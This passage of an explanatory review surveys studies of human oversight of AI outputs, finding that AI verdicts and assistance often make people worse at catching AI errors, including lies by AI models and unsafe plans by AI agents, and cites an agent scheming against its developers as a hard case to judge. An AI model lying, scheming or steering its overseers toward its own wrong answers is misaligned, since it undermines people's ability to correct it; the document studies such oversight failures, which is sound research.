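Jain and colleagues then collected enough ratings made with quotations to take a majority vote. This vote was correct on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, and combining it with the AI's other verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. That is two percentage points higher than with unassisted people, but the comparison isn't quite fair because many of the new raters may have had more practice. The unassisted votes came from the first round of the experiment, while the new round was open to anyone from the earlier ones.

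A third round suggests that practice matters a lot. Unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority vote with the AI was 90.3% accurate, and quotations raised this only to 90.5%. The full output with confidence scores lowered it to 88.9%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the 91.3%, so it is unclear how much of the two-point gain came from the quotations.

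Paying raters more for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. In a separate test, the team doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Every kind of help also increased the time people spent on each sentence.

The AI in these experiments was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the sentences came from 2023 and 2024. A current AI fact-checker would probably make fewer errors for people to catch.

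### Other tasks and newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested the same approach on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the test questions right, and the majority vote of people recruited online got 49.9% right. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

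People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limited the possible gain. The AI's confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions. On the questions where it was least confident, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people 28.4%, so handing all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

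Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. The gain was 17.4 points on questions that the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points on the others, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It doesn't meet Jain and colleagues' definition, because accuracy didn't fall where the AI was wrong. But it does suggest that people gained mostly by adopting correct answers and improved little at catching errors.

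*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a clearer loss. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included spotting lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, the majority vote of three people was right on about 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on about 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. People's errors also correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60), so a human reviewer could add more to one model's judgment than the other model could.

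The team tested two kinds of help. One showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. The other had Gemini split the task into smaller questions and fill in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how the majority vote changed:

| Help | All items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% to 20.6% |
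| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% to 21.8% |

Gemini's help modestly improved people's overall accuracy, but it made them much less likely to be right when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer needs them to be right. With Sonnet's help, the share of all items on which people could correct the AI fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by showing Sonnet's answers in random order and hiding its confidence, but people still often missed a correct answer that was listed. In one set of tests about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. People's accuracy at recognizing detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

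These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change. On two datasets, the models used to define "AI right" and "AI wrong" could search the web, while the versions that helped people couldn't. The team also tested rules for deciding whose answer to use, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

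Neither study tested quotations without answers, so neither contradicts the finding that such quotations are safer than verdicts. Shi and colleagues call this kind of help a promising starting point.

### Looking for support for an answer

People can also be misled by evidence they find themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the probabilities of two answers, read an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

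Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Participants were right about 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, though two others scored lower than nearly all of those participants.

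Recchia and colleagues suspect that when participants found support for any claim in an answer, they became more confident in its conclusion. This is a mistake when wrong answers also consist mostly of true claims. Suppose a reader gives an answer a 75% chance of being right, and that a typical claim checks out 90% of the time in right answers and 80% of the time in wrong ones. Confirming one claim should raise the reader's confidence only to

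(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 77%

A reader who confirms several easy claims and skips the doubtful one can end up far too confident. GPT-4 wrote research questions for half of the participants, but these didn't improve accuracy, and experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful.

Seeing arguments for both sides may help people catch a model's wrong answers. In another experiment with 192 people, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

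The raters who saw only quotations in the DeepMind study didn't know the fact-checker's verdict, which may have protected them from this bias. But they knew that an AI had written the sentence they were rating, and anyone who reviews a RAG answer has to read that answer. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice. Zhou's experiments with AI judges used a similar safeguard, but a person can give a judgment first only if they can reach one without help.

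Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is easy to open. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents a click away. People accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when the AI explained its verdict and 35.5% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone saw the verdict and could open the documents, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the verdict or of access to the documents. Explanations seem to have partly replaced reading, since 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

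### Skilled readers and gold labels

Quotations help only people who can judge what they mean. Comparing 58.8 mg with 40 mg is easy, but other judgments are much harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that most oversight methods assume a person can correctly judge each small piece of a task. One of its examples is deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming against its developers, which a reviewer could get wrong even with the complete results.

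Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers secretly included claims they already knew to be correct or incorrect, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About four fifths of these claims contained planted errors, so a specialist who rejected all of them would have scored about 80%.

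The specialists then reviewed verdicts and reasons from a series of increasingly capable AI systems, and after four rounds their accuracy reached 90.9%. This result is more encouraging for AI verdicts than the online raters' results, perhaps because of the specialists' expertise. But specialists who deferred to an accurate system would also have improved, so the rise alone doesn't show that they got better at weighing evidence.

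Huang and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they knew the answers to the hidden claims. Jain and colleagues also needed their gold labels, the majority verdicts of three trained fact-checkers, to find out that the AI's explanations were misleading people and that quotations had stopped helping by the third round. They expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and suspect that there is already no good way to obtain them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.
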